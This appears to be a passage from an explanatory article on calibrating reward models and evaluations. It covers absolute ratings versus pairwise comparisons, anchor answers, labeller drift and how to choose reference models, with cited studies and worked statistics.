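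With these quality labels, accuracy rose by 1 to 2 points at all four network sizes on PPE-Correctness, a benchmark of answers that are objectively right or wrong. On RewardBench, accuracy fell at every size, by up to 2.4 points. The researchers suspect the drop came from their general-purpose labels, which an AI system assigned coarsely and people only lightly corrected.

The quality labels did more to make the grades match their intended meanings. Expected calibration error for the three quality levels fell from 10.6% to 5.2%. The grades also moved towards the intended ends of the scale for 100 answers that experts had picked as clearly good and 100 they had picked as clearly bad. These clear cases are easy to grade, though, and a threshold matters most for borderline answers.

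Errors in a few labels can move an anchor far. Users often react badly when a chatbot correctly refuses a dangerous request, so Peng and colleagues corrected about 572 such reactions among WildReward's 186,000 training examples. Without the corrections, the smaller model's accuracy on test cases where refusing was right fell from 90.4% to 28.5%. A developer who anchors a harm scale to user satisfaction would need to check reactions to correct refusals first.

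### Ratings and comparisons together

The main objection to absolute labels is that people give them less consistently than comparisons.

Zhao, Lin and colleagues (2026) measured this difference in *Preferences Order, Ratings Anchor*, where 15 experts judged 150 Chinese paintings on five qualities, such as composition and brush technique. Five experts judged each painting, both by rating it from 1 to 5 and by comparing it with other paintings. On a measure of agreement that runs from 0 to 1, the experts' rankings scored 0.795 with comparisons and 0.697 with ratings. Agreement was still higher with comparisons when the researchers equalised the number of judgements.

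Comparisons couldn't put the paintings on the 1-to-5 scale, however. Zhao and colleagues therefore set the scale with anchors, which were the paintings whose ratings the experts closely agreed on, and used the comparisons to order the rest. They tried two statistical methods, whose scores differed by 0.157 points on average with the anchors and 0.282 without them. So a few reliable ratings can set the scale, and comparisons can replace the noisier ratings for ordering.

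Reward models also benefit from training on both ratings and comparisons. In *HelpSteer2-Preference*, Wang, Bukharin and colleagues (2024) collected comparisons for answers that already had ratings, which allowed the first matched test of the two approaches. A model that combined them scored 94.1 on RewardBench, the best of more than 140 reward models at the time. But adding ratings doesn't guarantee that scores are comparable across prompts, and NVIDIA warns against comparing them that way for one such model.

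Developers sometimes discard ratings they already have. *Interpretable Preferences via Multi-Objective Reward Modeling and Mixture-of-Experts* (2024) gives the example of UltraFeedback, a dataset with five-point grades and written descriptions that developers often reduce to preference pairs. This makes a pair of responses graded 5 and 4 look the same as a pair graded 2 and 1.

Absolute labels also cost more than comparisons, but a developer may not need many. The 1-to-9 model learned to judge role-play from 31,000 graded examples. Adding the same number of ungraded comparisons from other subjects raised its overall score on a role-play test from 65.4% to 70.2%. *PaTaRM* (2025) uses only comparison data to train a model that scores single answers, but without absolute labels, no human standard fixes what a given score means.

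### When labellers' standards drift

People's judgement of an anchor may change even though its text stays the same. Labellers who have spent months reading good answers may start to fail answers they once passed. A lower pass rate could then mean that the policy got worse or that the labellers got stricter.

Afsharrad and colleagues shifted the grades in their training data by one step. Even with every grade shifted, average accuracy on RewardBench stayed between 80.8% and 84.6%, compared with 84.3% for the original data, because the learned thresholds moved with the labels. The shift therefore had little effect on how well the answers were ranked, but it changed what each grade meant.

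A developer can detect drift in labellers' standards by mixing old anchor answers into each new batch without telling the labellers. Suppose an anchor answer passed a threshold 80% of the time in January and 60% of the time in June, and labellers' opinions are normally distributed with a standard deviation of 1. The corresponding z-values are 0.84 and 0.25, so the labellers' standard has risen by 0.59. Adding 0.59 to scores based on the June labels puts them back on the January scale.

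This correction assumes that the standard rose equally for all answers. If anchors about medicine shifted by 0.6 and anchors about cooking didn't move, a single correction will be wrong for at least one of those subjects. A developer therefore needs several anchors spread over subjects and quality levels.

### When reference answers become too easy

A reference answer from last year's policy may lose nearly every comparison with answers from this year's, so each further comparison provides little information. Estimating a score gap to a given accuracy takes 25 times as many comparisons when the true win rate is 99% as when it is 50%. A pass mark has the same problem when every sample passes. *Learning Distributions from Samples and Qualities* (2026) constructs such a case, in which the pass labels add no information but comparisons between the same samples still do.

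A reference can also be too hard to beat. *Mediocrity is the key for LLM as a Judge Anchor Selection* (Don-Yehiya, Yehudai and colleagues, 2026) used each of 22 language models in turn as the reference on 750 prompts and ranked the others by their results against it. The strongest model, o3, made the worst reference. It beat every other model on about 500 of the prompts, so those prompts couldn't separate the models by wins and losses. On average, two models got different results against o3 on 45% of the prompts, compared with 61% against o3-mini, the most informative reference.

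That difference changes how many prompts a test needs. To detect that one model beats another on 55% of the prompts that separate them, an evaluator needs about 1,010 prompts with the better reference and 1,370 with o3. Ten prompts and a few models were enough to identify the least informative references in advance. Don-Yehiya and colleagues conclude that developers must keep adjusting the reference to match the ability of the models they compare.

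After a reference is replaced, new scores can't be compared directly with earlier ones. Kaufmann and colleagues note that comparisons determine relative scores only among items linked by a chain of comparisons. A developer who adds a new reference near the policy's current level therefore has to compare it with the old one, or have the same labellers rescore both.

Suppose the policy is 6 points above the old reference, so it wins 99.75% of the time. With 900 direct comparisons, the estimated gap has a standard error of about 0.67. The developer could instead add two references between them, 2 points apart, and run 300 comparisons for each of the three steps, which lowers the standard error to about 0.31. Summing the three gaps gives the right total only if score gaps add up. Bradley-Terry assumes they do, but language model judges sometimes violate this assumption on individual prompts.

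Zhao and colleagues describe a way to place many new items on an old scale with fewer comparisons. They had a vision-language model compare 50 paintings with one another, froze the resulting scores, and then compared each new painting with only ten of the 50. They estimate that this takes about 31,000 comparisons, while comparing every painting with every other would take 4.5 million. But a painting better than all 50 would win all ten comparisons, and its exact score would again depend on extrapolation. The pool therefore needs new paintings as the items being scored improve.

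A safety threshold shouldn't move just because nearly every answer passes it. If 99.9% of a policy's answers are safe, the threshold no longer helps rank policies, but it still marks the standard the developer promised to meet. To rank them, the developer can add stricter anchors beside it.
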